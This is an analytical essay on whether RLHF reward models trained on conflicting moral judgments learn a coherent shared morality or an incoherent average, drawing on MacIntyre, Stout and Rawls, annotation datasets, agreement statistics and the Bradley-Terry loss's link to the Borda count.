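# What reward models learn from conflicting moral judgments: a shared moral language or an incoherent average

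## What a moral creole is, and what an incoherent average would be

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how good people would judge the reply to be. Some papers call it a preference model. Developers usually start from a base model, a language model trained to predict text, and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs the score. Paid or invited annotators then compare two replies to the same prompt and say which is better, and training adjusts the network until the replies they chose tend to score higher than the others. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

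The score then replaces the annotators' judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chat model writes thousands of replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to read these replies, so whatever the reward model learned from the annotators' choices also affects conversations they never considered.

Often one reply is better by anyone's standards, because its code runs or its date is right. But people also ask chatbots whether to report a friend's theft, or what to say to a parent who wants help to die. On such questions, annotators may disagree because their moral standards differ, rather than because they are careless or prefer shorter answers. The reward model has to score these contested cases too. It might learn a workable common morality from people who started with very different standards,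 or it might blend those standards into verdicts that fit none of them. Philosophers debated much the same alternatives about whole societies in the 1980s, and the terms used here come from that debate.

### MacIntyre's fragments

Alasdair MacIntyre opened *After Virtue* (1981) with a science fiction scenario. According to an essay in the Church Life Journal, he had in mind Walter Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, in which monks after a nuclear war work with scraps of scientific textbooks and instruments, not fully realising that they are no longer doing science. MacIntyre suggests that modern people similarly keep using moral words that once belonged to a larger scheme, and lack the means to notice what is missing.

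In the scheme MacIntyre means, moral rules told people how to get from human nature as it was to human nature as it could be if it reached its proper end, its telos. Modern philosophers gave up the idea of such an end but tried to keep the rules. Hume, Kant and Kierkegaard agreed to a surprising extent about which rules to keep (those on promises, truth-telling and fidelity in marriage), and each looked for a new basis for them in some feature of human beings as they are, such as reason, desire or the power to choose. MacIntyre holds that this search had to fail because the rules were meant to guide people toward the end that these philosophers had given up. What remained were "incoherent fragments of a once coherent scheme of thought and action". He calls utility and rights, the newer notions introduced to fill the gap, "moral fictions".

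MacIntyre finds the symptom in moral arguments that never end. In a dispute over taxation, one side appeals to the right to property and the other to the injustice of inequality. Each argument follows from its own premises, but the two sides share no standard for weighing those premises against each other. MacIntyre calls such premises incommensurable. Because reasons can't settle the dispute, each side comes to hear the other's moral claims as pressure. He thinks emotivism, the theory that moral statements only express feelings, is wrong about what moral words mean but describes fairly well how people now experience their use.

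At least one writer has applied this argument to reward models. In *AI Alignment is missing the most obvious thing*, a draft that the forum LessWrong rejected automatically, Davydov contends that anyone who aggregates preferences assumes that the good is something individuals have separately, and that one can measure it and add it up. He says the result is emotivism, with preference presented as value. Davydov is a philosopher, offers no experiment, and expects to be wrong about some of the machine learning, so the draft is evidence only that someone has made the connection. One step looks doubtful, because an annotator who picks the reply that tells the user to keep a promise may be applying a rule rather than reporting what she wants, and her click looks the same in either case.

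If MacIntyre is right, fragments of different moral traditions conflict within individuals as well as between them. An annotator who reasons from rights in one comparison and from consequences in the next would be typical, and a reward model trained on her judgments alone could be incoherent. If an experiment finds incoherence in a model trained on a thousand people's judgments, that does not by itself show that combining them was the cause.

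### Bricolage, Esperanto and creole

Jeffrey Stout, a philosopher of religion at Princeton, replied to MacIntyre in *Ethics After Babel* (1988). According to EBSCO's summary, *Ethics After Babel by Jeffrey Stout*, he started from MacIntyre's description of the contemporary scene but rejected the hope of a return to moral unity. Stout sees making a moral language out of older pieces as the ordinary condition of moral thought. He calls this bricolage, the French term for a handyman's work with whatever is lying about. Alan Donagan's review of the book in the London Review of Books quotes his explanation that bricoleurs take collections of odds and ends and "put some of them together to serve the purposes of the moment".

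Thomas Aquinas, on this view, was a bricoleur who worked with materials from Augustine and Aristotle. Martin Luther King was one too. In EBSCO's example, his "I Have a Dream" speech combines the biblical promised land with the freedom and equality of the Declaration of Independence. Few people, if any, seem to have been puzzled by the speech, though on MacIntyre's account it should be a collection of mismatched pieces from two schemes.

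Stout contrasts bricolage with Esperanto, the invented language that L. L. Zamenhof published in 1887 for everyone to share. *Forester, Bricoleur, and Country Bumpkin* (2008), in a discussion of Aquinas, describes the moral counterpart of Esperanto as a system like Kant's, free of any tradition's peculiarities and meant to prevail over all traditions. The same chapter cites Michael Walzer's remark that Esperanto is closer to European languages than to any others, and that moral Esperanto likewise ends up resembling some particular position. Donagan, himself a Kantian, found the Esperanto joke tiresome, since Kant wrote in German and talk of human dignity uses words that people already understand. That is a fair objection to the joke, but it doesn't refute Walzer's observation, which anyone writing neutral principles for a chatbot has to take into account.

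Creoles arise differently. Groups that have to trade or work together without a common language make do with a pidgin, which has a small vocabulary and a structure that varies from speaker to speaker. The blog post *Pidgins and creoles* describes pidgins as makeshift and mostly short-lived. Children who grow up among pidgin speakers may turn the pidgin into a creole, a full language in which they can say whatever they need to say, though linguists dispute how many creoles developed in that order. *Language at the Limits of the Human* describes Tok Pisin, in Papua New Guinea, as a new, pidginized language of indentured labourers in the colonial period, which missionaries began to consider for evangelism when it had become associated with deceit and moral dissolution. It is now an official language of the country, and many people there grow up speaking it.

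Stout's example of a moral creole is human rights. The philosopher Michael Quirk, in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, summarises him as holding that liberal societies rest on a thin consensus of platitudes and what Quirk calls the "well-entrenched Creole dialect" of human rights, which people with very different ideas of a good life can use. A fuller definition, which goes a little beyond Quirk's summary, is that a moral creole is a moral language that began as a makeshift between groups and became rich enough to reason in.

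The history of human rights partly supports the comparison. Kellman recalls in *Omnilingual Aspirations* that the victorious powers of 1945 wrote "fundamental human rights" into the preamble of the United Nations Charter, and that more than three years of negotiation followed among what were by then 58 members, leading to the Universal Declaration of 1948. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on the Declaration's philosophical grounds, liked to repeat a colleague's remark that they all agreed about the rights on condition that no one asked them why. MacIntyre calls these same rights moral fictions. He and Stout could agree on most of the facts about where the vocabulary of rights came from, but they disagree about whether that origin disqualifies it.

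Stout's optimism is based on an argument by Donald Davidson, a philosopher of language. Suppose an explorer translates a foreign word as "cruel" and then finds that the speakers apply it to gentle acts, admire whoever performs them and see no link with pain. She should conclude that her translation is wrong. Two people must agree on a great deal about cruelty before they can disagree about whether a particular act is cruel. Davidson inferred that nobody could recognise a wholly alien system of beliefs as a system of beliefs. Stout, on Quirk's account, went further and inferred that MacIntyre's rival vocabularies cannot be as isolated from one another as they look, and that every moral disagreement can in principle be settled.

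Stout's book therefore lists platitudes, which Placher (1989) quotes in *After Babel*: nuclear destruction would be bad, torturing innocents for fun is abhorrent, and nobody should hold up the murderer Charles Manson as a model to the young. Most people, Stout adds, also think it better to protect peaceful fellow citizens of another religion than to restart the religious wars. The list is deliberately dull, because people stop noticing that they agree on such things. In another passage Placher quotes, Stout says that the torture of innocents has always been wrong, whether or not anyone recognised it, so he does not think that agreement makes the platitudes true.

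Training a reward model is not bricolage on Stout's own account. *Forester, Bricoleur, and Country Bumpkin* quotes him as saying that the word stands for "what we all do when using ethical language self-consciously". A bricoleur looks over the pieces and decides which to use. The chapter objects that much moral judgment doesn't work this way, because people with settled virtues mostly judge without consulting their principles. Whoever is right about people, no one makes such choices once developers have chosen the annotators and written their instructions. An optimiser then fits a network to a hundred thousand clicks, and no one decides which part of whose morality goes in.

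The creole is the better comparison because the children who complete a creole do not plan it either, and experiments on language learners suggest that children can make inconsistent speech more regular than they heard it. But those children talk to one another and find out at once when someone doesn't understand them, whereas a reward model learns from a fixed record of choices and gets no such feedback.

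### Stout's consensus and Rawls's

A moral creole is easily confused with what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asks how a society of Catholics, Kantians, utilitarians and others can stay just and stable when none of them will convert the rest. He answers that each can endorse the same political conception of justice, one that covers basic liberties and institutions, for reasons internal to its own outlook. For example, a Catholic may base freedom of conscience on the nature of faith, and a Kantian may base it on autonomy. Rawls distinguishes this consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the strength to win.

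Rawls restricts the agreement to justice and leaves the good to each outlook, whereas Stout wants agreement on a good, although a provisional one. In a passage that Donagan quotes with approval, Stout asks his readers to think of liberal institutions as aiming at "a widely-shared but self-limiting consensus on the highest good achievable". On the most natural reading, this consensus is self-limiting because people who count toleration and civil peace as part of the highest good achievable have a reason, from inside the consensus, not to force their other convictions on anyone.

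He also wants people to bring their deeper reasons with them. *Talking Democracy*, a First Things review of his later book *Democracy and Tradition* (2004), reports that his main worry about Rawls's influence was that it encourages religious believers to withdraw from public life. According to the review, we should hesitate over a theory that would exclude a speech like Lincoln's Second Inaugural Address, which talks of divine judgment.

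Annotators' choices capture neither kind of consensus in full. If a Catholic and a Kantian choose the same reply, the data record their shared conclusion but not the reasoning that led each of them to it. Rawls's citizens agree on a whole conception of justice, which is much more than a series of matching choices, and Stout's citizens have listened to each other's reasons. A looser sense of "overlapping consensus" fits such data better, namely agreement on any conclusion that people reach from different moral outlooks. A reward model could match that kind of consensus without encoding any of the reasons for it.

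### What Donagan and Quirk object

Stout suggested in passing that disagreement over abortion might be like cosmologists' disagreement over the origin of the universe: nobody knows what would settle it, yet settling it by rational means does not seem impossible. Donagan's main objection begins with this comparison, which he thinks is plainly false. Cosmologists lack observations, whereas each side of the abortion dispute is confident that it already has the principles it needs, and no one expects further medical facts to make a difference. That leaves only examining the principles directly, which Donagan thinks Stout has forbidden as the sin of Babel. So the bricoleur can build only with the two sides' principles and arguments. Because some of these contradict others, taken as a whole they cannot warrant anything he makes out of them.

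Stout responded to Donagan after Donagan's death. The publisher's description on Open Library mentions a postscript that answers him and the theologian Stanley Hauerwas, and Stout's CV dates the expanded edition containing it to January 2001. In one sentence of the postscript, quoted in the chapter on Aquinas, Stout says that a bricoleur has to decide which ethical concepts to use as well as which beliefs to accept. That sentence points towards an answer, which is that bricolage is selective. Stout's gloss had the bricoleur put *some* of the pieces together, and *Bricolage and the Purity of Traditions* (2012), a defence of the practice in Christian ethics, also describes it as selective retrieval. Someone who takes three principles from one side and two from the other, and drops whatever conflicts with them, may end up with a consistent set.

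Donagan could still ask what warrants the selection, but his own review contains a usable answer. Defending Kantian ethics against the charge that it needs foundations, he compares it with Newton's mechanics. Physicists accept Newton's laws as a body because they make sense of their domain better than rival laws do, and an awkward result can lead physicists to correct them. That standard doesn't depend on where the principles came from, so a set drawn from different sources could meet it as well as a set that Kant deduced.

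This reply does not work for a method that gives weight to every annotator's choice and drops none of the principles behind those choices. Donagan's objection applies fully to such a method. The method's results can fairly be called an incoherent average, which one can define as a set of verdicts, produced by combining rival standards, that no consistent standard would yield.

Quirk questions the other component of Stout's consensus, its thinness. He grants that people share moral platitudes but questions how useful they are. If someone condemns a terrorist attack on an unjust regime by saying that one may not do evil to promote good, everyone may accept the maxim, but a defender of the attack can still reply that killing people who passively support a tyranny is not evil. Similarly, hardly anyone disputes that there is a right to life, but people disagree about its scope and whether it applies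 in a particular case.

Quirk argues that shared generalities can settle a dispute only if the parties also share middle-level principles or what Wittgenstein called agreement in judgment. Middle-level principles are specific enough to guide a type of case without dictating every verdict, such as the rule that military strategies which depend on systematically harming noncombatants are incompatible with justice and courage. Agreement in judgment is a trained sense of how a general rule applies, which nobody could write out in full. Without either, people who appeal to rights and platitudes share "little more than a rhetorical style". Walzer, though sympathetic to thin morality, came close to this view. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* reports that he held that minimal agreement cannot replace a defence of fuller values on their own terms.

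Quirk offers the obvious reply on Stout's behalf, that people can work out interpretations as they argue rather than in advance. He accepts this reply but doubts that it helps, because such argument requires people who will let a better argument change their minds, and he thinks liberal institutions, being neutral about the good, do little to produce them. His evidence is a study of corporate managers whose working morality amounted to pleasing the boss, and polls in which Americans voted their economic interests against their own views of justice. He calls both examples anecdotal and describes his disagreement with Stout as largely empirical, which seems right.

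Quirk's objection gives a reason to expect reward models to learn little from written maxims. Annotators, however, provide large numbers of verdicts on particular cases instead, and if they share a skill of judgment, those verdicts would reflect it. Quirk draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that attempts to program intelligence as explicit rules failed because rules could not capture this background of unstated skill. His argument in its original form does not apply to a network that learns from examples. But if the annotators' training in judgment differs as much as their principles do, the data contain no common skill for the network to learn.

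### Why "nobody holds it" settles nothing

We can't tell a moral creole from an incoherent average by checking whether any one annotator would endorse all of the reward model's verdicts on contested cases. A creole is nobody's language when it begins, so a moral creole could fail this check too. No labourer arrived on the plantations speaking Tok Pisin, and no delegation came to San Francisco in 1945 already holding the morality of the Universal Declaration.

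Many people hold that abortion is permissible after rape and otherwise wrong. Both verdicts follow from the principle that a person owes another the support of her body only if she knowingly ran the risk that the other would come to depend on it. The verdicts can still look like a compromise between two opposing views, because the manner of conception cannot matter to someone who believes that the fetus has a full right to life, or to someone who believes that a woman's authority over her own body decides the question. Many people on each side reject the principle, and it may not be a good one, but it is consistent and need not have come from either side. If a reward model scored replies in line with both verdicts, the fact that no annotator held both would not show whether its scoring was coherent.

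### Four tests

The simple check is inadequate, so this report uses the four tests below instead. Neither Stout nor his critics propose them, but each test addresses a point in their dispute.

The **unanimity** test checks whether the reward model gives the higher score to a reply that annotators of every moral standard prefer. Stout's platitudes are the reason for this test. Passing would prove little, because an average of identical verdicts would favor the same reply. Failing would be more informative, because it would show that the model had not learned even the judgments its annotators shared.

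Another test is whether the model's output shows where annotators split because their standards differ. Stout's consensus is self-limiting, so those who share it know roughly where it stops. A competent speaker of the language of rights, for example, knows that other competent speakers disagree about capital punishment. A single score can convey little of this. Suppose that sixty out of a hundred annotators choose one reply. The hundred may belong to two camps, each completely convinced, or all of them may have found the replies nearly equal and picked almost at random. The counts are the same in both cases, so a model that learns only from the counts can't score the two cases differently. It could still pass the test indirectly, for example by scoring a reply that lays out the dispute above replies that take a side without mentioning it.

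**Consistency.** Do the verdicts on related cases fit a single standard? This is a checkable version of Donagan's point, but it needs two precautions. First, any list of verdicts that doesn't flatly contradict itself will fit some rule if the rule can name every case, so the standard has to depend on differences that a person could offer as reasons. Second, following MacIntyre, if individual annotators already mix standards, the fair comparison for a reward model is each annotator's own consistency. Nobody expects annotators to be as consistent as a finished moral theory, so the model shouldn't be held to that standard either.

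**Acceptance** depends on whether people who hold rival standards could use the result and correct it. Correcting it is harder, because annotators can affect a finished network only through another round of comparisons, if the developer runs one. Speakers of a language, by contrast, can shift the use of "cruel" by arguing about whether it covers a new practice. Rawls also distinguished between putting up with something because nothing better is available and endorsing it for one's own reasons, and people may accept a set of verdicts in either way. A survey that measures only user satisfaction will not distinguish the two.

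None of the four shows whether the verdicts are true. A slave-owning society could have a rich moral language in which its free members argued fluently and corrected one another, and Stout would still say the society was wrong about slavery.

The tests also identify results that are neither a creole nor an average. If one group of annotators greatly outnumbers the others, the reward model may learn that group's standard. Its verdicts could then be very consistent and match everyone's on the platitudes, but they would hide the split and give the minority nothing of their own to accept or amend. Or the model may learn something closer to a pidgin, and give its highest scores to replies that mention several points of view, advise care and suggest talking to someone qualified. Such replies offend few people and seldom contradict one another because they commit to so little. Quirk's complaint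 about platitudes then applies word for word, and the replies don't help a user who has to decide by Friday whether to report a friend.

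## What annotators compare and what the data leave out

A teacher discovers that a colleague and close friend bullies students in class. She fears that reporting it will end the friendship. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave this dilemma and 99 others to three annotators and asked which option they would choose. Suppose the teacher instead asked a chatbot what to do, and the developer wanted preference data on her question. An annotator would see the question with two or more replies and mark the best one. The resulting row in the dataset would contain the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, but it would leave out much of what one would want to know about the moral judgment behind the choice.

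### The replies on offer

Some developers supply the prompts, and others let annotators write them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 participants to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people around them would disagree about. This produced many more contested cases than ordinary chatbot traffic would probably contain.

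A contested question can show how annotators disagree morally only if the replies differ on the contested point. If one reply tells the teacher to see the head privately and the other tells her to see the head and keep notes, an annotator who puts loyalty to friends first can't express that priority by choosing between them.

Developers usually get the replies that annotators compare by sampling from one or more models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that such samples vary little in the values they express. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among replies selected to lean towards, for example, secular or traditional values. Preferences varied widely within every country. Yet when 21 language models answered the same everyday prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards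 secular values, and towards self-expression over security. On average, a set of four sampled replies contained a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time. Asking a model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the lack of variety affects training. They took PRISM's prompts, had a language model pick whichever reply better matched a given value, and trained models on the picks. With ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as chance would predict. With deliberately varied replies, they won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The same judge applied one value throughout, so conflict among annotators can't explain the failure. None of the four methods they tried trains a separate reward model, and their prompts include requests for travel tips and writing help as well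 as moral questions. Still, a reward model learns from the same kind of comparisons, so it could appear to reflect common ground on a question simply because no annotator saw the alternative.

### From a choice to a label

Projects give annotators quite different instructions. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good. Other projects ask which reply is more helpful or less harmful, and annotators may read those words differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Two people who both think the teacher should report her friend might therefore choose different replies, one for its kindness and the other for its account of the complaints procedure, and the data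 would show a disagreement that isn't moral.

A forced choice also hides how sure the annotator was, and whether she had a view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. PRISM's participants instead set a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Researchers can derive rankings from such scores, but not the reverse. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's.

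When several people judge the same item, researchers often keep only the majority's answer, as Shafiei and colleagues did. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers also filter out or give less weight to items with high disagreement, which would remove many contested cases first. But much preference data has no majority to take. Each prompt has only one annotator in both PRISM and HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. In such data, a split over the teacher's dilemma would show up only as different people's choices on similar prompts, and any combining of their judgments would happen in training.

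The data often leave out the annotator's identity too. This is the obvious example of what researchers call hidden context, which is anything that shaped a choice but never reaches the reward model. Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset partly to keep such information. Their comparison of the three datasets shows how much the records differ.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
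|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Choices linked to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Written comments | None | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

### Why the missing reasons matter

Suppose two annotators both prefer the reply that tells the teacher to report. One believes that children have a right to be safe at school. The other has noticed that a teacher who keeps quiet may lose her job for negligence, as happens in the version that Shafiei and colleagues used. Their labels are identical, but the two may well disagree if we change the case so that nobody will find out that the teacher kept quiet. Stout's bricoleur has to choose among principles, and anyone who has only the verdicts must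 first work out which principles produced them.

People may also find different values in the same piece of reasoning. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) describes two annotators who read an argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One connected it with universalism, because such a system gives everyone an equal opportunity. The other connected it with achievement and personal security, because the system would deal with problems more effectively. A majority label would hide this difference. The researchers used the separate annotations to train a classifier to predict from the text which arguments people would read differently. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. This suggests that the disagreement followed a pattern, at least among the study's four annotators,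 who all had a Western background.

A researcher could recover some of the annotators' reasons from their choices alone. If an annotator prefers reporting when the teacher's job is at stake and silence when it isn't, the researcher can tell that the job affects her judgment. This requires a dataset that includes both cases and links both choices to her, so the reasons are harder to recover when the data omit annotators' identities.

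Asking annotators for their reasons is more direct, but their answers need some caution. One annotator for Community Alignment praised a reply for "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at different speeds. These reasons are at best partly moral. In PRISM, the reasons participants gave for choosing a model, recorded as ratings, correlated only weakly with what they had called important in an earlier survey. Kirk and colleagues think the task's design may be partly responsible.

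### How far people agree on moral items

Two people who choose between two options by tossing coins will agree half the time, so raw agreement makes people look more like-minded than they are. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two people, and Fleiss's kappa compares more than two.

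The three annotators in the study by Shafiei and colleagues first chose an option after reading only the dilemma. Each pair agreed on 65 to 68 per cent of the dilemmas. Chance alone would give about 50 per cent, so their agreement exceeded chance by roughly 16 of a possible 50 points, for a Fleiss kappa of 0.32. They chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option, which raised kappa only to 0.36. The paper calls this moderate agreement, though on the most common scale it would count as fair. The same annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 when judging which option was better for the person described, here the bullying friend. They evidently understood the situations in much the same way but still disagreed about what to do, rather as Donagan would have expected.

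The pairwise agreement rates imply that all three annotators chose the same one of the two options on only about half of the dilemmas. On the rest, the majority vote overruled one annotator. The 100 resulting labels do not distinguish unanimous choices from two-to-one splits.

This study is small and its items are dilemmas, so we should not expect agreement to be as low across a whole preference dataset. A low kappa also doesn't prove that the annotators held different standards, because annotators who have no settled view and pick more or less at random will lower it just as much.

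### Annotators who contradict themselves

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF back to the assumptions that people have preferences and that all preferences can be measured. Ghafouri and colleagues tested something close to these assumptions by looking for annotators who had judged nearly the same thing twice. They used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, most of them borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100.

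Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meaning of sentences to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the score shifts within annotators. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of their pairs of similar prompts, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7 per cent.

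The details of this support MacIntyre much less than it seems at first. It looks like good evidence for him because he expected fragments of different standards to conflict within a single person.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be the same request in different words and the other four to differ in harmfulness. One of those four contrasts gaining the trust of children under 12 with gaining that of teenagers, so a gap of 15 points may be sensible. The paper's classification implies that in about 106 of the 240 conflicting cases, the annotator had simply scored the more harmful prompt clearly higher. On the three equivalent pairs, 70.8 per cent of annotators' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7 per cent were more than 30 apart. Some of those gaps are hard to defend. One person gave 100 to a request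 for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

For PRISM, the main analysis finds that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) are inconsistent, while an appendix gives 54.9 per cent of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In the appendix, the rate stays between 54 and 55 per cent whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, so differences between prompts can hardly be the cause of the inconsistencies. Participants scored up to four replies to each opening prompt. If the larger pool includes those replies, many of the inconsistencies may just be people preferring one reply to another, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to do. Even among the 136 pairs, about half involved different replies.

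That leaves 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, answers from people with no real opinion to report. For example, one participant scored an ordinary greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team classified another 14 as constructed preferences, judgments people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In one case, a participant gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

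The Kanye West example is the closest to what MacIntyre describes, because one person holds two standards and has no way to rank them. However, only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden content. Scores can also change when preferences don't, since someone who scores everything lower in the afternoon may still choose the same reply. The study therefore doesn't show how often annotators would reverse a choice between two replies, and such choices are what most reward models learn from. Noise and real differences between items probably account for more of the reported inconsistency than fragmented moral standards do, although the data don't rule out fragmentation.

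Dropping inconsistent annotators would change the moral content of the data as well as its quality. In PluriHarms, the half of annotators whose ratings varied more within a type of harm, relative to their own usual spread, also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so removing them would make the remaining verdicts stricter. According to the paper's abstract, such filtering reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, but an appendix reports 17 prompts, about 11 per cent of the 150.

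### Who the annotators are

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and include samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. They all speak English, and Kirk and colleagues say that the group still skews white, Western and educated. Zhang and colleagues hired people in five countries through a data-labelling company, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are not in English. Zhang and colleagues also provide a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

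In DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, many people rate each conversation. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes the DICES raters as demographically balanced, with information on their gender, race and age. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, and states that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating and poor task design.

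PluriHarms gives some reason to doubt that a demographically balanced panel will also have a balance of moral outlooks. Li and colleagues recorded their annotators' politics, religiosity and education, and gave them questionnaires on values and moral judgment. Together, these traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the model included interactions between them. Features of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent. Li and colleagues note that the design limits what traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between prompts. People with different moral outlooks may also agree about the dangers of a prompt and still disagree about whether the teacher should report her friend. Even so, a developer who balances a panel by age, gender and ethnicity can't assume that it represents the main moral standards in the population.

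### When a language model does the rating

Sometimes the annotator is a language model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two replies against a written principle and picks the reply that fits it better. These choices replace human labels on harmlessness in the reward model's training data.

It is unclear how much preference data now comes from such raters. Ghafouri and colleagues write that language-model judges increasingly replace human evaluators, but they give no figures. They leave open whether human preference data will matter less as developers turn to synthetic supervision and to rewards that a program can verify, though they maintain that human judgments remain central to safety training and personalisation. Outsiders have had little information because, as Lambert and colleagues noted in 2023, developers had seldom released their reward models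 or evaluated them rigorously.

AI raters need written principles, and whoever writes them can decide which moral ideas to include and which to drop. This is much closer to Stout's bricolage than collecting clicks is, and other people can read the principles and argue with them. But Quirk's objection still applies, because sharing a maxim doesn't settle how to apply it, and an AI rater applies the principles using whatever sense of judgment it picked up in its own training. Even a simple instruction leaves room for error. When Zhang and colleagues told their model judge to pick the reply closer to one broad value, it matched human labels on 85.8 per cent of test comparisons for secular against traditional values, and on 78.3 per cent for self-expression against survival.

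Second, a single rater can make the labels more uniform even if no one has reached agreement. A reward model trained on them might then give consistent verdicts simply because the labels all came from one source. When principles conflict, the rater would have the discretion that annotators had, and would use it in much the same way thousands of times. If people would divide evenly over the case of the bullying friend but the rater always prefers the reply that says to report, the dataset won't show that division.

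## How the training loss combines conflicting rankings

When a dataset records people's disagreement about a case, some rows favour one reply and others favour its rival. Training combines these rows into one score for each reply by adjusting the scores to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the recorded choices. Under certain conditions, the standard loss ranks replies in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

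### The formula and the loss

Write r(a) for the score of reply a. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The exponential function turns each score into a positive number, and a's chance of winning is its number divided by the sum of both. Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(r(a)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), which depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

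For a single comparison, the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

If the two replies have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen reply leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss across all comparisons. Each comparison pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected one's down, and the push is as large as the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. A choice the model already predicted with confidence therefore changes the scores little.

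If 60 of 100 annotators choose *a* over *b*, the opposing effects of their choices on the model's scores cancel out when the model predicts a 60 per cent chance that *a* is chosen, which happens when it scores *a* about 0.41 higher than *b*.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list assumptions under which the formula describes annotators. Each reply has one true utility, a number for how good it is. Each annotator adds her own bias to the utilities and picks the reply with the higher sum. The differences between these biases follow the same bell-shaped distribution for every pair of replies. On these assumptions, annotators disagree because they make errors in judging the same true utilities, which is plausible when they are judging which summary is clearer. But if half the annotators think a daughter should report her father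 and half think she should not, the two replies get equal fitted scores, even though neither half thinks they are equally good.

### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which scores the loss produces when annotators do not share one utility. In their model, a reply's utility also depends on hidden context, such as who the annotator was or, in HH, whether she was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. For any two replies, let p(a, b) be the share of contexts in which a has the higher utility, with a tie counting as half. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over all replies b, or roughly how often a beats a randomly chosen reply. Jean-Charles de Borda's voting rule, which awards points for each place on a ballot (with four candidates, 3 for first place, then 2, 1 and 0), produces the same order.

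Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores which minimise the loss rank a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory applied to AI training. At the minimum, the pushes on each reply's score cancel, which happens only when the model's predicted average win rate for that reply equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reply's score, so a reply with a higher actual rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The equation fixes only each reply's average win rate, so the model may be badly wrong about a particular pair.

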